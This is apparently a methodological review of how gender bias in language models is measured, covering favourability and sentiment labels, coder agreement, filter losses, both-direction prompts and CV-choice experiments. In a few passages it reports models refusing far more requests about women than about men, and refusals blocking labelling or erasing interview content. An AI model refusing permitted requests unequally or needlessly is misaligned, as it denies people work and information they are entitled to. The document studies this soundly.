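Optimism about social programmes could also look like favouritism towards women. Economists mostly test treatments that are meant to help people, and these seldom do harm. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) collected reported effects and model forecasts for recent experiments and found relatively few negative values in either. A model that tends to predict that programmes work will usually be right about a programme that helps women, whatever the model's associations with women. The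 regression cannot separate this optimism from a preference for women, because it includes gender favourability but not sentiment. Positive conclusions on "other topics" were associated with higher accuracy in four of the six regressions.

Counterfactual pairs would give a cleaner test. A researcher could describe the same training scheme once for unemployed women and once for unemployed men, and count how often the model predicted a rise in earnings for each group.

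Newer models can forecast the size of an effect as well as its direction, which allows a finer comparison. Chen and colleagues removed exact figures from 86 conclusions because earlier research suggested that predicting size was still too hard. By late 2026, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations in Vivalt's sample of 862 effects from 21 papers. Vivalt used only experiments whose results became public after the model's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have been recalling them. With numerical forecasts, a researcher could check whether a model overestimates benefits more often for women than for men.

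GPT-4o chose among statements that Claude had extracted or written, and it wrote no descriptions of women or men itself. Even a convincing preference in these predictions would therefore not show that GPT-4o writes more positively about women.

### The evidence cited for a pro-female tendency

A p-value of 0.057 would be more persuasive if earlier research had found the same tendency. Chen and colleagues justify their favourability label by saying that language models may tend to generate pro-female content, and they cite *Aligning with Whom?* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023), but that paper measured something else.

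Sun and colleagues had four models rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails on a scale from 1 to 5, then compared these ratings with American women's and men's ratings of the same texts. The models' ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the women's ratings than with the men's on both tasks. Because the models produced only numbers, these results don't show how favourably they would describe women.

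Sun and colleagues later changed the method, added five models and retitled the paper. The revised version, Sun, Choi and colleagues' *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), measured the distance between each model's rating and the average rating from each sex. It gives even less support to the idea that models generally lean towards women.

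| Task | Models significantly closer to women's ratings | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 1 of 9 | 0.046 points |
| Politeness | 5 of 9 | 0.065 points |

Both differences are tiny on a five-point scale. The gaps between ethnic groups were often much larger. On politeness, GPT-3.5's ratings were 0.27 points further from Black people's ratings than from white people's. Sun and colleagues now describe the gender result as a minor bias in politeness only.

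Studies of generated text already offered better evidence for the claim, such as the results for actors and actresses in Meta's *Llama 2* report. Those results have their own weaknesses, but they at least concern what models write about women and men.

For the sentiment label, Chen and colleagues cite *Large Language Model (LLM) Bias Index* (Oketunji, Anas and Saina, 2023) as evidence that sentiment bias affects generated text as well as topic bias. Oketunji and colleagues gave 18 prompts to GPT-4, two for each of nine kinds of bias, and collected one short reply to each. They scored the replies with TextBlob, the dictionary-based program that Huang used for teacher evaluations.

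Their index is supposed to combine several kinds of bias with a penalty for unvaried training data. In the published code, however, every part except a fixed penalty of 0.2 comes from the same sentiment score, s:

index = |s| + 0.2 + 1.5 × |s| = 0.2 + 2.5 × |s|

The formula ignores the sign of s, so a favourable text and an equally hostile one get the same index. A higher index means stronger sentiment, but it doesn't show whether the text favours anyone.

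The gender prompts were about "the role of women in technology" and "the challenges faced by men in nursing careers". The replies scored 0.8875 and 0.3765, which correspond to sentiment strengths of 0.275 and 0.071. The prompts differ in occupation as well as sex, and describing a role calls for different words from describing challenges. GPT-4's reply about women praised pioneers such as Ada Lovelace and Grace Hopper, while its reply about men described stereotyping and patients who refuse male nurses, so the topic alone could account for the gap in scores.

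The other scores also suggest that the index measures little more than vocabulary. A summary of the principles of Buddhism scored 0.8192, almost as much as the text on women in technology. The reply quoted in the paper repeats the word "right" eight times as it lists the Noble Eightfold Path, and "right" may well count as praise in a dictionary of rated words. An explanation of how poverty affects education had the lowest score.

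Oketunji and colleagues changed the topic with every prompt, so their results cannot show sentiment bias in addition to topic bias. They acknowledge that sentiment may capture only part of bias and can miss differences in word choice or theme.

### What a label of +1 or −1 can mean

Even with a larger sample and stronger results, the favourability label would be hard to interpret because it combines effects on two groups into one number. The conclusions in this table are invented, and the codes are the ones Claude's instructions seem to require.

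| Conclusion | Effect on women | Effect on men | Sentiment | Favourability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring raises women's exam marks | Gain | None reported | +1 | +1 |
| Longer shifts damage men's health | None reported | Loss | −1 | +1 |
| Training raises everyone's pay, but men's by more | Gain | Larger gain | +1 | −1 or 0 |
| Employers call back women less often than equally qualified men | Loss | Relative gain | −1 | −1 |
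| Removing names from applications closes the gap in callbacks | Gain | Relative loss | +1 | +1 |

Mentoring that helps women and shifts that harm men both receive +1. A model might predict women's gains well and men's losses badly, and a single coefficient would average the two. The training scheme is hard to code at all because it benefits women but leaves them further behind men. Separate labels for the effect on women and the effect on men would remove both problems.

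The label also records who gains in the experiment and ignores the writer's stance, so the finding about callbacks would count as "pro-male or anti-female" even in a paper that criticises the employers.

This could even reverse the meaning of the regression. If a model tends to predict that employers discriminate against women, it will be accurate when experiments find such discrimination. Those findings are labelled −1, so its accuracy will lower γ. By Chen and colleagues' reading, the model would seem to favour pro-male conclusions. If the same model also tends to predict that training schemes help women, its accuracy on those schemes will raise γ. The two tendencies could cancel out, leaving a γ near zero that hides both.

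It is also unclear whether Claude had to judge the conclusion or the experiment around it. The question in the prompt is about the conclusion, but the paper describes the label as a judgement of the context. An experiment on scholarships for girls might seem favourable to girls even if its conclusion was that the scholarships had no effect.

The option "none of the above" adds a smaller ambiguity. Chen and colleagues attribute all the missing observations to content filters, so they presumably kept the conclusions that Claude labelled this way and coded them as 0. A 0 would then mean that a conclusion affects both sexes equally, that it is unrelated to gender, or that Claude could not classify it. They do not report how many conclusions received each label, so readers cannot tell whether γ depends on hundreds of conclusions or a few dozen.

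### Labels lost to content filters

Claude's labels were missing for 306 of the 1,261 conclusions, or 24 per cent. Chen and colleagues say a content filtering policy stopped Claude from generating them. They ran the regressions on the remaining 955 conclusions.

Random losses would only make the estimates less precise, but losses that depend on the subject matter can create a false result. Suppose there are 60 conclusions favourable to women and 60 favourable to men, and a model predicts 48 of each correctly, or 80 per cent. A filter then blocks 20 of the conclusions favourable to men because they describe crude discrimination against women. These were easy to predict, and the model had 19 of them right. It predicted 29 of the remaining 40 correctly, or 72.5 per cent, so it now seems better at predicting conclusions that favour women.

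The cause of the losses is uncertain. Anthropic's undated help page *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* states that this message generally comes from measures to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, and does not reflect a judgement about whether the content is proper. If the same filter blocked the labels, the losses might have little to do with sensitive subjects. But the labelling prompts asked for a single letter or a list of percentages, neither of which would reproduce a published text.

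Other systems do lose more data on some subjects than on others. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how offensive a man would find a text, 4.0 per cent of its answers were not valid ratings, compared with 16.9 per cent for a woman and 71.1 per cent for a Black person. GPT-4 gave no invalid answers for any group.

A similar problem arose in research on firearm violence. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived such violence. The researchers report that the models' guardrails, the built-in limits on what a model will write, erased a substantial part of the men's stories.

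Filters that react to the names of groups may also wrongly flag neutral research findings. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial services that screen text for hate speech, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the developers of Perspective API. All five relied heavily on words for social groups. Depending on the service, 9 to 35 per cent of the harmless texts wrongly flagged were descriptive statements. Replacing a male term with a female one in the same sentence raised the hate score slightly on average. The audit did not include Claude's filter, but a conclusion about how employers treat women is the kind of descriptive statement that such a service might flag.

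Chen and colleagues could have checked, without any more labels, whether the 306 lost conclusions differed systematically from the 955 they kept. They already had accuracy figures for all 1,261 conclusions, so they could have compared the two groups on accuracy. They could also have read the lost conclusions to see how many concerned gender.

### Labels without a human check

Chen and colleagues describe three manual checks, none of which covered the labels. They checked that the extracted designs did not reveal the results, that the extracted conclusions matched the papers and that the false alternatives were as intended. They found 377 conclusions that were incomprehensible or did not appear in the original paper. If only these were removed, Claude failed on 23 per cent of its extractions. Judging which sex a finding favours requires more interpretation than copying it from a paper, so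 the labels needed checking at least as much.

Labelling errors can raise or lower γ. Random errors usually shrink it. If Claude swapped +1 and −1 in a tenth of the cases where it used them, γ would fall by about a fifth. Systematic errors can distort γ more. Claude and GPT learned from similar kinds of text and may share assumptions about women and men. If Claude tended to label ambiguous findings as favourable to women, and GPT predicted those same findings easily, γ would rise even if GPT had no preference.

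Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often unchecked labels lead researchers to false conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. In most of these errors, the analysis missed a real effect.

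Baumann and colleagues found that the error rate approached 70 per cent when a p-value was close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the only notable p-value for gender in Chen and colleagues' regressions is 0.057. They also found that researchers could produce a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and prompts tested. There is no sign that Chen and colleagues did this, but they used one labelling model and report one wording of the favourability question, so a reader cannot tell whether another choice would have changed the favourability result.

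Human labels protected well against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for uncorrected mixtures of the two. A hundred labels would cover about a tenth of the 955 conclusions. But a sample that small can easily miss a real effect, and even with 1,000 human labels, about 20 per cent of Baumann and colleagues' conclusions were wrong.

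## Human coders, sentiment classifiers and what their labels miss

Human labels can correct a model's labels only if the people who assign them apply the same rules consistently. Researchers write these rules in a codebook, which defines each label, gives examples and explains how to handle doubtful cases. Two or more coders then label the same texts separately, and the researchers measure how closely the coders agree.

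### What a codebook decides

*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used a codebook that records a speaker's position separately from how the speaker portrays women. A search of House of Commons debates for speeches on women's votes and political rights found 6,531, dating from 1809 to 2004. Coders can label a speech's stance as for, against, both or irrelevant, and its sexism as hostile, benevolent, both or neither, using Glick and Fiske's two types. A speech in favour of votes for women can therefore also be labelled sexist, which a single label from pro-male to pro-female could not record.

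Two researchers, a man and a woman, coded a random sample of 300 speeches, which took each of them about 40 hours. They disagreed about 106 speeches and settled the labels by discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set.

Some codebooks use one label for both whom a text is about and whom it favours. Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, had people and models label web passages as male, female or neutral. They defined "male" as biased towards men, but asked labellers to consider how often gendered words occur and whether the passage represents all genders equally. A passage that describes severe depression, with "a man" as the sufferer, counts as male, and so does one that promises seven reasons why men make great entrepreneurs. The label mostly records whom a passage is about, so reading it as favourability would be a mistake.

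A program that counts words can't reliably answer even this simpler question. Another passage describes a nine-year-old boy whose mother brought him to a clinic. The program rated it neutral because it contains words for both sexes, although the boy is the patient.

Researchers also have to decide what disagreement between coders means. *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on online sexism, distinguishes prescriptive codebooks, which require every coder to apply one belief, from descriptive ones, which are designed to capture coders' different beliefs. Disagreement is an error to reduce under a prescriptive codebook but part of the result under a descriptive one.

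### Agreement beyond chance

Coders can agree often simply because one label is very common. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 texts is favourable to women.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 texts. But each coder said yes to 10 per cent of the texts. If they had labelled at random at that rate, both would have said yes 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time and no 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed on 82 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 18 per cent they achieved:

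κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each coder had said yes to half of the texts, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 88 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

In the parliamentary sample, 54 per cent of the speeches were irrelevant, so a program that always answered "irrelevant" would match the final labels that often but have a kappa of zero. The two coders agreed on stance for 79 per cent of the speeches (κ = 0.64), while Claude matched the final labels for 83 per cent (κ = 0.71). The coders had already discussed and corrected those final labels, so Claude's higher score does not make it more reliable than they were. Claude also agreed more closely with DeepSeek V3 (0.78) and GPT-5 (0.74) than with the human labels, but models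 can share mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

The web passages show that accuracy can hide weak agreement. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o matched the human label for 77 per cent of the 893 passages, but 71 per cent of the passages were neutral, and its kappa was only 0.33. The human coders reached 0.58 on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two coders. Adding one example of a neutral passage to the prompt raised the kappa of a small Llama model from 0.22 to 0.57, although its accuracy rose only from 75 to 82 per cent.

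A high kappa shows only that coders apply a rule in the same way. Two coders who count every compliment as favourable to women will agree perfectly, and both will miss benevolent sexism.

### Degrees of bias from best-worst choices

A yes-or-no label puts a mildly stereotyped sentence in the same class as an openly contemptuous one. Rating scales allow degrees, but one coder's 7 may be another's 4. *Fifty Shades of Bias* (Hada, Seth and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems with best-worst scaling, in which coders compare texts instead of scoring them.

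Hada and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 short English texts from prompts designed to produce different amounts of gender bias. Twenty coders at Microsoft Research India looked at four texts at a time and chose the most and the least negatively biased. These two choices determine five of the six pairwise comparisons among the four texts. If A is the most biased and D the least, A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D, so only the order of B and C is unknown.

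Each text appeared in eight sets of four, and two or three coders judged every set, so each text received 16 to 24 judgements. Its score is the share of judgements in which coders chose it as most biased minus the share in which they chose it as least biased. A text chosen as most biased in 9 of 20 judgements and least biased in 3 would score (9 − 3)/20 = 0.3. Hada and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, on which this text would score (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65.

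To test reliability, they randomly split the judgements of each set into two halves, ranked the texts from each half and correlated the results. Over 100 splits, the correlation averaged 0.86 for the scores and 0.87 for the ranks, so the coders as a group produced a stable ranking. Other coders might rank the texts differently, since these 20 all lived in India, worked for one employer and had at least a first degree.

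The scores are also relative, so a text near 0 was among the least biased of these 1,000 but may still be biased. Nor do the scores show which gender a text stereotypes. A sentence that blames a woman for delaying a trip by taking forever to get ready scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 for a sentence about a grandfather who tells his grandsons that boys don't cry.

Flattering stereotypes tended to rank in the middle. Words typical of the middle range included "angel", "pretty" and "chivalry", while the top range contained open comparisons between women and men. The instructions specified negative bias, which may have lowered the ranking of compliments.

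Programs built to detect offensive language matched the human ranking poorly. Toxicity scores from Perspective API, a Google service, had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking. GPT-4 reached 0.81 when given eight scored examples, but it rated the sentence about the delayed trip at only 0.25.

### Sentiment programs with a bias of their own

A sentiment program can score two otherwise identical sentences differently because one mentions a woman and the other a man. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition. They used 11 templates to generate 8,640 sentences, including pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". Each system predicted either how positive a sentence was or how strongly it expressed one of four emotions, on a scale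 from 0 to 1.

| What the system predicted | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |

Depending on the task, between 75 and 86 per cent of the systems consistently scored one gender higher. The average differences in these systems were no more than 0.03, but the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. Race had a more one-sided effect on sentiment. Of 36 systems, 29 gave higher scores to sentences with European American names and four gave higher scores to those with African American names.

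Systems with no significant difference were not necessarily better. On the four emotions, their scores for the two sentences in a pair typically differed by 0.04 or more, a larger gap than in the systems with a consistent bias, but the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of these systems also performed poorly on ordinary tweets.

Researchers who score generated text with such a program add its gender gap to the model's. A gap of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 equals 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is as large as the average gap that Meta reported for models with post-training. Meta used VADER, which was not among the 219, so their gaps do not explain Meta's result. But they show why a study needs to test its sentiment programs on gender-swapped records before using them, as Rickman did.

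Later tests have extended the method to language models. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) used the same set of sentences on four small models. For the word "displeasing", the smallest gave an average anger score of 67 out of 100 when the sentence mentioned a man and 43 when it mentioned a woman. Another model's scores for men and women differed by less than two points on each of nine anger words. Instead of fixed templates, *BTC-SAM* (2025) has a language model write the sentences, such as one about a leader whose followers admire "his" decisions, and then swap the gender. These sentences are more varied, but the model may introduce its own stereotypes.

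The choice of sentiment program does not always change a study's conclusion. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* rescored its texts with VADER instead of a trained classifier, and the scores shifted but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

Gender cues can also affect labels unrelated to tone. In *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), six language models judged whether statements were true, with the speaker's job title in a neutral, male or female form. Changing only the form of the title reversed between 5.8 and 23.6 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model and the two forms compared. Some models changed their verdicts in no clear direction, while five showed a significant lean.

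#### Errors that depend on the writer's gender

Programs can also label women's and men's own writing with different accuracy. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where users tag each post with their mood. Dictionaries, trained classifiers and language models all made more errors on men's posts. The dictionaries and classifiers confused positive with negative moods significantly more often in men's posts than in women's in 115 of 144 combinations of program and mood. No combination had a significant difference in the other direction.

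In a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, human coders also made more errors on men's texts, choosing the wrong emotion for 27.8 per cent of them and 23.6 per cent of women's. Trained classifiers learn from human labels, so part of their bias may come from errors like these.

Smirnov and colleagues calculated how large a false difference this can create. If a program misses a share e of the emotional posts by women and e + Δ of those by men, and both sexes express the emotion equally often, women will appear to express it more often by

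k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

With error rates of 20 per cent for women and 30 per cent for men, k is 0.8/0.7 − 1, or 14 per cent. k exceeded 10 per cent in nearly half of the combinations they tested. The problem concerns the writer's gender, so it affects studies that use women's and men's writing as a human baseline, but not comparisons of a model's own texts about women and men.

### When tone affects other labels

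A labeller asked about stance or favourability may respond partly to tone. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) looked for this effect in labels of political leaning. Experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labelled 1,265 news articles as left, centre or right. GPT-4o-mini, a version of it with extra training on such labels, and Llama 3.3 labelled the same articles. Chatterjee then estimated how much each labeller's choice shifted when an article was more positive about a group of topics.

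Sentiment had no significant effect on the expert labels or Llama's in any of nine groups of topics. It had a significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's labels in one group and on the specially trained version's in three. These effects were small, about 0.01 to 0.02 of the distance between neighbouring labels for each point of sentiment. The effect was larger among the 335 articles that discussed foreign affairs, where a rise in sentiment from −0.3 to 0 moved the specially trained version's label about a tenth of that distance to the left.

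The contrast with the experts is weaker than the significance tests suggest. On foreign affairs, the full-sample estimate was −0.014 for the experts and −0.013 for the specially trained model, although only the model's was significant. Chatterjee acknowledges that the study may have been too small to detect an effect in the experts' labels. The evidence for a contrast is stronger on social issues and the Trump presidency, where the model's estimates pointed in the opposite direction to the experts'. The sentiment scores came from Llama, and nobody checked them against human ratings.

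Favourability labels can contain the same error. Suppose an article calls a company's pay gap "shameful" and reports that women there have won a rise. The women gain, but a model that follows tone might label the article unfavourable to them. Comparing sentiment with favourability would then show a link that the labeller had created. An accuracy check might not reveal this, since the specially trained model was also the most accurate, scoring 72 out of 100 on a standard measure against 50 for the ordinary version. A more direct test would be to describe the same outcome in warm and in harsh words and see whether the label changes.

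### Compliments and benevolent sexism

The opposite error is to miss an unfavourable message because its wording is kind. The codebook in *People Make Better Edits* (2023) distinguishes messages that are sexist because of the speaker's beliefs from those that are sexist because of the speaker's phrasing. One example of benevolent sexism is "Women's sacrifices continue to ensure the future of this country's sons." The codebook counts this apparent tribute as sexist because it values women only through their male relatives. The codebook also states that offensive language alone does not make a message sexist.

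Compliments that do little harm individually can be harmful as a pattern. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) points out that associating women with a flattering word such as "attractive" can disadvantage them if it weakens their association with words such as "professional".

Jha and Mamidi (2017) made an early attempt to detect such compliments automatically. In *When does a compliment become sexist?*, they sorted tweets into hostile, benevolent and other. Their best program scored 87 out of 100. But they had found the benevolent tweets by searching for phrases and hashtags that usually signal benevolent sexism, so the program may have learned to recognise those phrases rather than the attitude.

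Human coders can rely on such signals too. A pilot study for *Call me sexist, but* (2020) found that coders were more likely to judge a tweet sexist if it began with the words in the title. The researchers therefore removed the phrase before the main round of labelling.

The parliamentary speeches show how often benevolent sexism accompanies support for women. Claude judged 2,942 speeches to be relevant.

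| Type of sexism | Speeches for women's representation | Speeches against |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 46% |
| Hostile only | 2% | 20% |
| Benevolent only | 17% | 11% |
| Both | 2% | 24% |

In 1867 Sir George Bowyer supported votes for women but thought it indecorous for them to attend the hustings, so he proposed voting papers instead. In 1913 Charles Roberts also supported votes for women but used hostile language, calling the actions of militant suffragettes hysterical. Coders would group both men with supporters if they labelled only stance, and with opponents if they labelled only sexism.

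The human coders found sexism in 66 of the 300 sample speeches and Claude in 39. When Claude marked a speech as hostile or benevolent, it was usually right, but it found fewer than half of the cases that the coders identified. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table. If benevolent sexism is harder to spot in a friendly speech, the difference between supporters and opponents may also be smaller than it looks.

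Khursheed and colleagues ran a sentiment program on the speeches that Claude had marked as sexist. It rated 87 per cent of the hostile speeches and 77 per cent of the benevolent ones as negative. The program scores each speech as a whole, and benevolent sentences often appear in long, combative speeches, so benevolent sexism can receive a negative score as well as a positive one.

### Asking each claim in both directions

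Researchers can also ask a model for its stance directly, but the answer depends on which group the claim favours. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models whether they agreed with the claim "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers" and with its reverse. They put each claim to every model 30 times in each of 12 languages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, coded the answers from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, with 0 for refusals and non-committal answers.

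The overall score is half the difference between the two results:

score = (agreement with the pro-male claim − agreement with the pro-female claim) / 2

All ten models had negative scores, which indicate a preference for female managers. The scores ranged from −0.18 for DeepSeek V3.2 to −0.51 for GPT-5.2. Guey and colleagues report that the models strongly rejected the pro-male claim and more weakly endorsed the pro-female claim.

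Their figures do not fit the second part of that description. The formula reverses the sign of answers to the pro-female claim, and the published results for the two claims average to the overall score only if they already include this reversal. A positive published figure for the pro-female claim therefore means disagreement with it. The table shows agreement with each claim, with the original sign restored.

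| Model | Male managers more effective | Female managers more effective | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −2.00 | −0.98 | −0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.82 | −0.89 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.72 | −0.94 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large | −1.21 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.17 | −0.80 | −0.18 |

On this reading, nine of the ten models rejected both claims, and rejected the pro-male one more firmly. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick, was almost neutral on the pro-female claim, although its published overall score does not match its other figures. GPT-5.2 strongly disagreed that men make better managers and merely disagreed that women do. This is still unequal treatment, but much milder than agreeing that women are better managers.

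The result also shows why both directions need to be tested. A researcher who asked GPT-5.2 only about male managers might conclude that it favoured women, while one who asked only about female managers might conclude the opposite.

The remaining difference is one of intensity, so it depends on how the coding model separated "disagree" from "strongly disagree". A second model recoded 600 answers and agreed on 96 per cent of them (κ = 0.94). The two models differed only on intensity, and too rarely to explain a gap of about one point. Guey and colleagues do not report a comparison with human coders.

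### Refusals as missing data

Coding a refusal as 0 counts it as a neutral opinion. In *BiasLab*, 41 per cent of GLM-4.7 Flash's answers about managers were refusals or otherwise non-committal, and its overall score was −0.30. Dividing that score by the remaining 59 per cent gives an average of −0.51 for the answers that expressed an opinion. The same calculation gives −0.54 for GPT-5.2, which was non-committal in 6 per cent of its answers. The two models therefore differed mainly in how often they expressed an opinion. This correction is possible because Guey and colleagues report the rate of neutral answers separately.

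The problem is greater when a model refuses more often for one gender. Balestri (2025), in *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with sensitive requests, mostly about sex and partly about violence. Four of the requests had versions about men, women and people of unspecified gender. The table shows the average share of attempts that each model answered, with 30 attempts per request.

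| Version of the request | ChatGPT-4o, June 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No gender given | 63% | 73% |
| About men | 56% | 68% |
| About women | 7% | 33% |

Both models answered far more often when the request concerned men. The gap varied between requests, and four requests are too few to estimate a general rate reliably. Both models are also old. But refusal rates this unequal could distort any study that scores only completed texts.

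Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 prompts about women and 100 about men, with each set split evenly between mild and harsh subjects. Every text on a mild subject scores 0.4 for sentiment and every text on a harsh subject scores −0.4, whatever the gender. The model answers all the mild prompts, but only 10 of the 50 harsh prompts about women and 40 of the 50 about men.

| | Mild texts | Harsh texts | Average sentiment |
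|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Men | 50 | 40 | 0.04 |

The model seems to write much more positively about women, although it treats the sexes identically whenever it answers. Counting refusals as 0 would reduce the gap from 0.22 to 0.12. Comparing only the pairs in which the model answered both versions would remove the gap in this example, but it would also discard the refusals. These are themselves a difference in treatment, so a study should report them separately.

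It is unclear whether refusals favour women. A model that declines to write about violence against women may protect them, but it may also deny them information if it declines harmless requests about their bodies. A smaller gender gap can also come from behaviour that few people would call an improvement. Balestri found that the gap was smaller in Gemini 2.0 than in ChatGPT-4o partly because Gemini accepted more violent requests about women.

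Refusals can also make a model's associations harder to see. In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Hafner (2025) writes that early models answered the question "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, while modern ones decline to answer. Hafner and two colleagues instead examined the probabilities that 16 models assigned to words that could complete a sentence. They found that all 16 models had learned a rigid, two-sex concept of gender, which was stronger in larger models. This is evidence that associations can persist when a model no longer states them, but it does not show that those associations are hostile to women.

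### One paragraph under six fields

Separate fields can record what a single label from −1 to +1 leaves out. Consider this invented paragraph, of the kind a model might write for a company newsletter:

"Elena is the heart of our sales team. She remembers every birthday, and her warm smile calms the most difficult clients. When the regional manager's job came up, she graciously stepped aside for Daniel, who had just rescued two failing accounts. We would be lost without her."

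| Field | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who is described | Mainly Elena, briefly Daniel | Elena is the subject of every sentence but the last, which is also about her |
| Topic | Work, with the emphasis on personal relations | Birthdays and smiles take up more space than sales |
| Tone | Positive towards both | "Heart", "warm", "graciously", "rescued" |
| Agency | Low to moderate for Elena, high for Daniel | She supports and gives way; he solves a business problem |
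| Stance | Approves of Elena's decision | "Graciously" presents stepping aside as a virtue |
| Who gains | Daniel | He gets the job |

A sentiment program would rate the paragraph as favourable to Elena. A coder with only one favourability label might choose +1 for the praise, −1 for the lost promotion or 0 because the two seem to balance. Coders who chose differently might still agree about every fact in the paragraph. With separate fields, they would probably agree on who is described and who gains, and disagree mainly about agency and stance. Calculating kappa for each field would show which fields need a clearer rule in the codebook.

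Coders could add a field for benevolent sexism, but this paragraph is a borderline case because it praises one woman for warmth and self-denial without attributing either to women in general. Only counterfactual pairs could show whether the model links these qualities to gender.

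## Choosing between a man's and a woman's CV

When a model has to choose between two job applicants, its choice shows whom it favours, so researchers don't have to judge whether "gracious" is a compliment or whether a gloomy sentence makes its subject look good. If the CVs are equally good on average and only the names reveal gender, a model that consistently picks one sex more often favours that sex, whatever reasons it gives. Scores out of ten can be compared in the same way. Economists have long tested employers by sending them matching applications under different names, and researchers now give similar tests to language models. Most of these tests have found an advantage for women.

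### Twenty-two models and seventy professions

For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), Rozado had language models write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. The CVs contained no names or other signs of gender. Rozado then gave each of 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one headed with a man's name and the other with a woman's, and asked it to pick the better candidate. Rozado then repeated the comparison with the names swapped. A model that judged only the content would pick the same CV both times, so it would choose the man once and the woman once. GPT-4o-mini extracted the winner's name from each answer, a much simpler task than labelling tone or favourability.

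The models made about 30,700 valid choices and chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of them. The lead for women was statistically significant in every model. Women led in all 70 professions, although the lead among carpenters was small enough to be due to chance. The lead tended to be larger in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48). Adding a line to each CV that stated the candidate's gender raised women's share to 58.9 per cent.

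#### The advantage of coming first

The models also tended to choose the candidate who came first in the prompt, doing so in 63.5 per cent of cases. Of the 22 models, 21 showed a significant preference for the first candidate, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking preferred the second.

The woman came first in one version of each pair and second in the other, so these two averages show how gender and position combined. If a is the share of cases in which the models chose the woman when she came first, and b is the share when she came second, then

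(a + b)/2 = 0.569 and (a + 1 − b)/2 = 0.635

which gives a = 0.704 and b = 0.434.

| Candidate | Chosen when first | Chosen when second |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70.4% | 43.4% |
| Man | 56.6% | 29.6% |

Being listed first raised a candidate's chances by 27 percentage points, about twice the 14 points from having a woman's name. An employer who always listed the man first would therefore end up with more men than women, even though the models favoured women. Order can also hide a preference, because a model that always picked the first candidate would choose women exactly half the time in this design, even if it would favour one gender when order had no effect.

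#### Neutral labels

Rozado next replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman. The models chose Candidate A in 52.3 per cent of cases. They had no information about which candidates were men, so this slight preference was for the label rather than for men.

When Rozado gave each label to men and women equally often, every model's choices split evenly between the sexes. This is expected, because the prompts no longer contained any sign of gender. The result confirms that the lead for women came from the names and not from a flaw in the pairing, but it does not show that the models would treat women and men equally if they knew the candidates' gender.

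### Why a choice can reveal more than a rating

Rozado also had the models rate each CV on its own, from 1 to 10. Women's CVs scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and the gap was not significant in any single model. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a gap of that size would put the woman ahead in at most about 54 per cent of pairs, so the ratings do not fully explain why the models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of direct choices.

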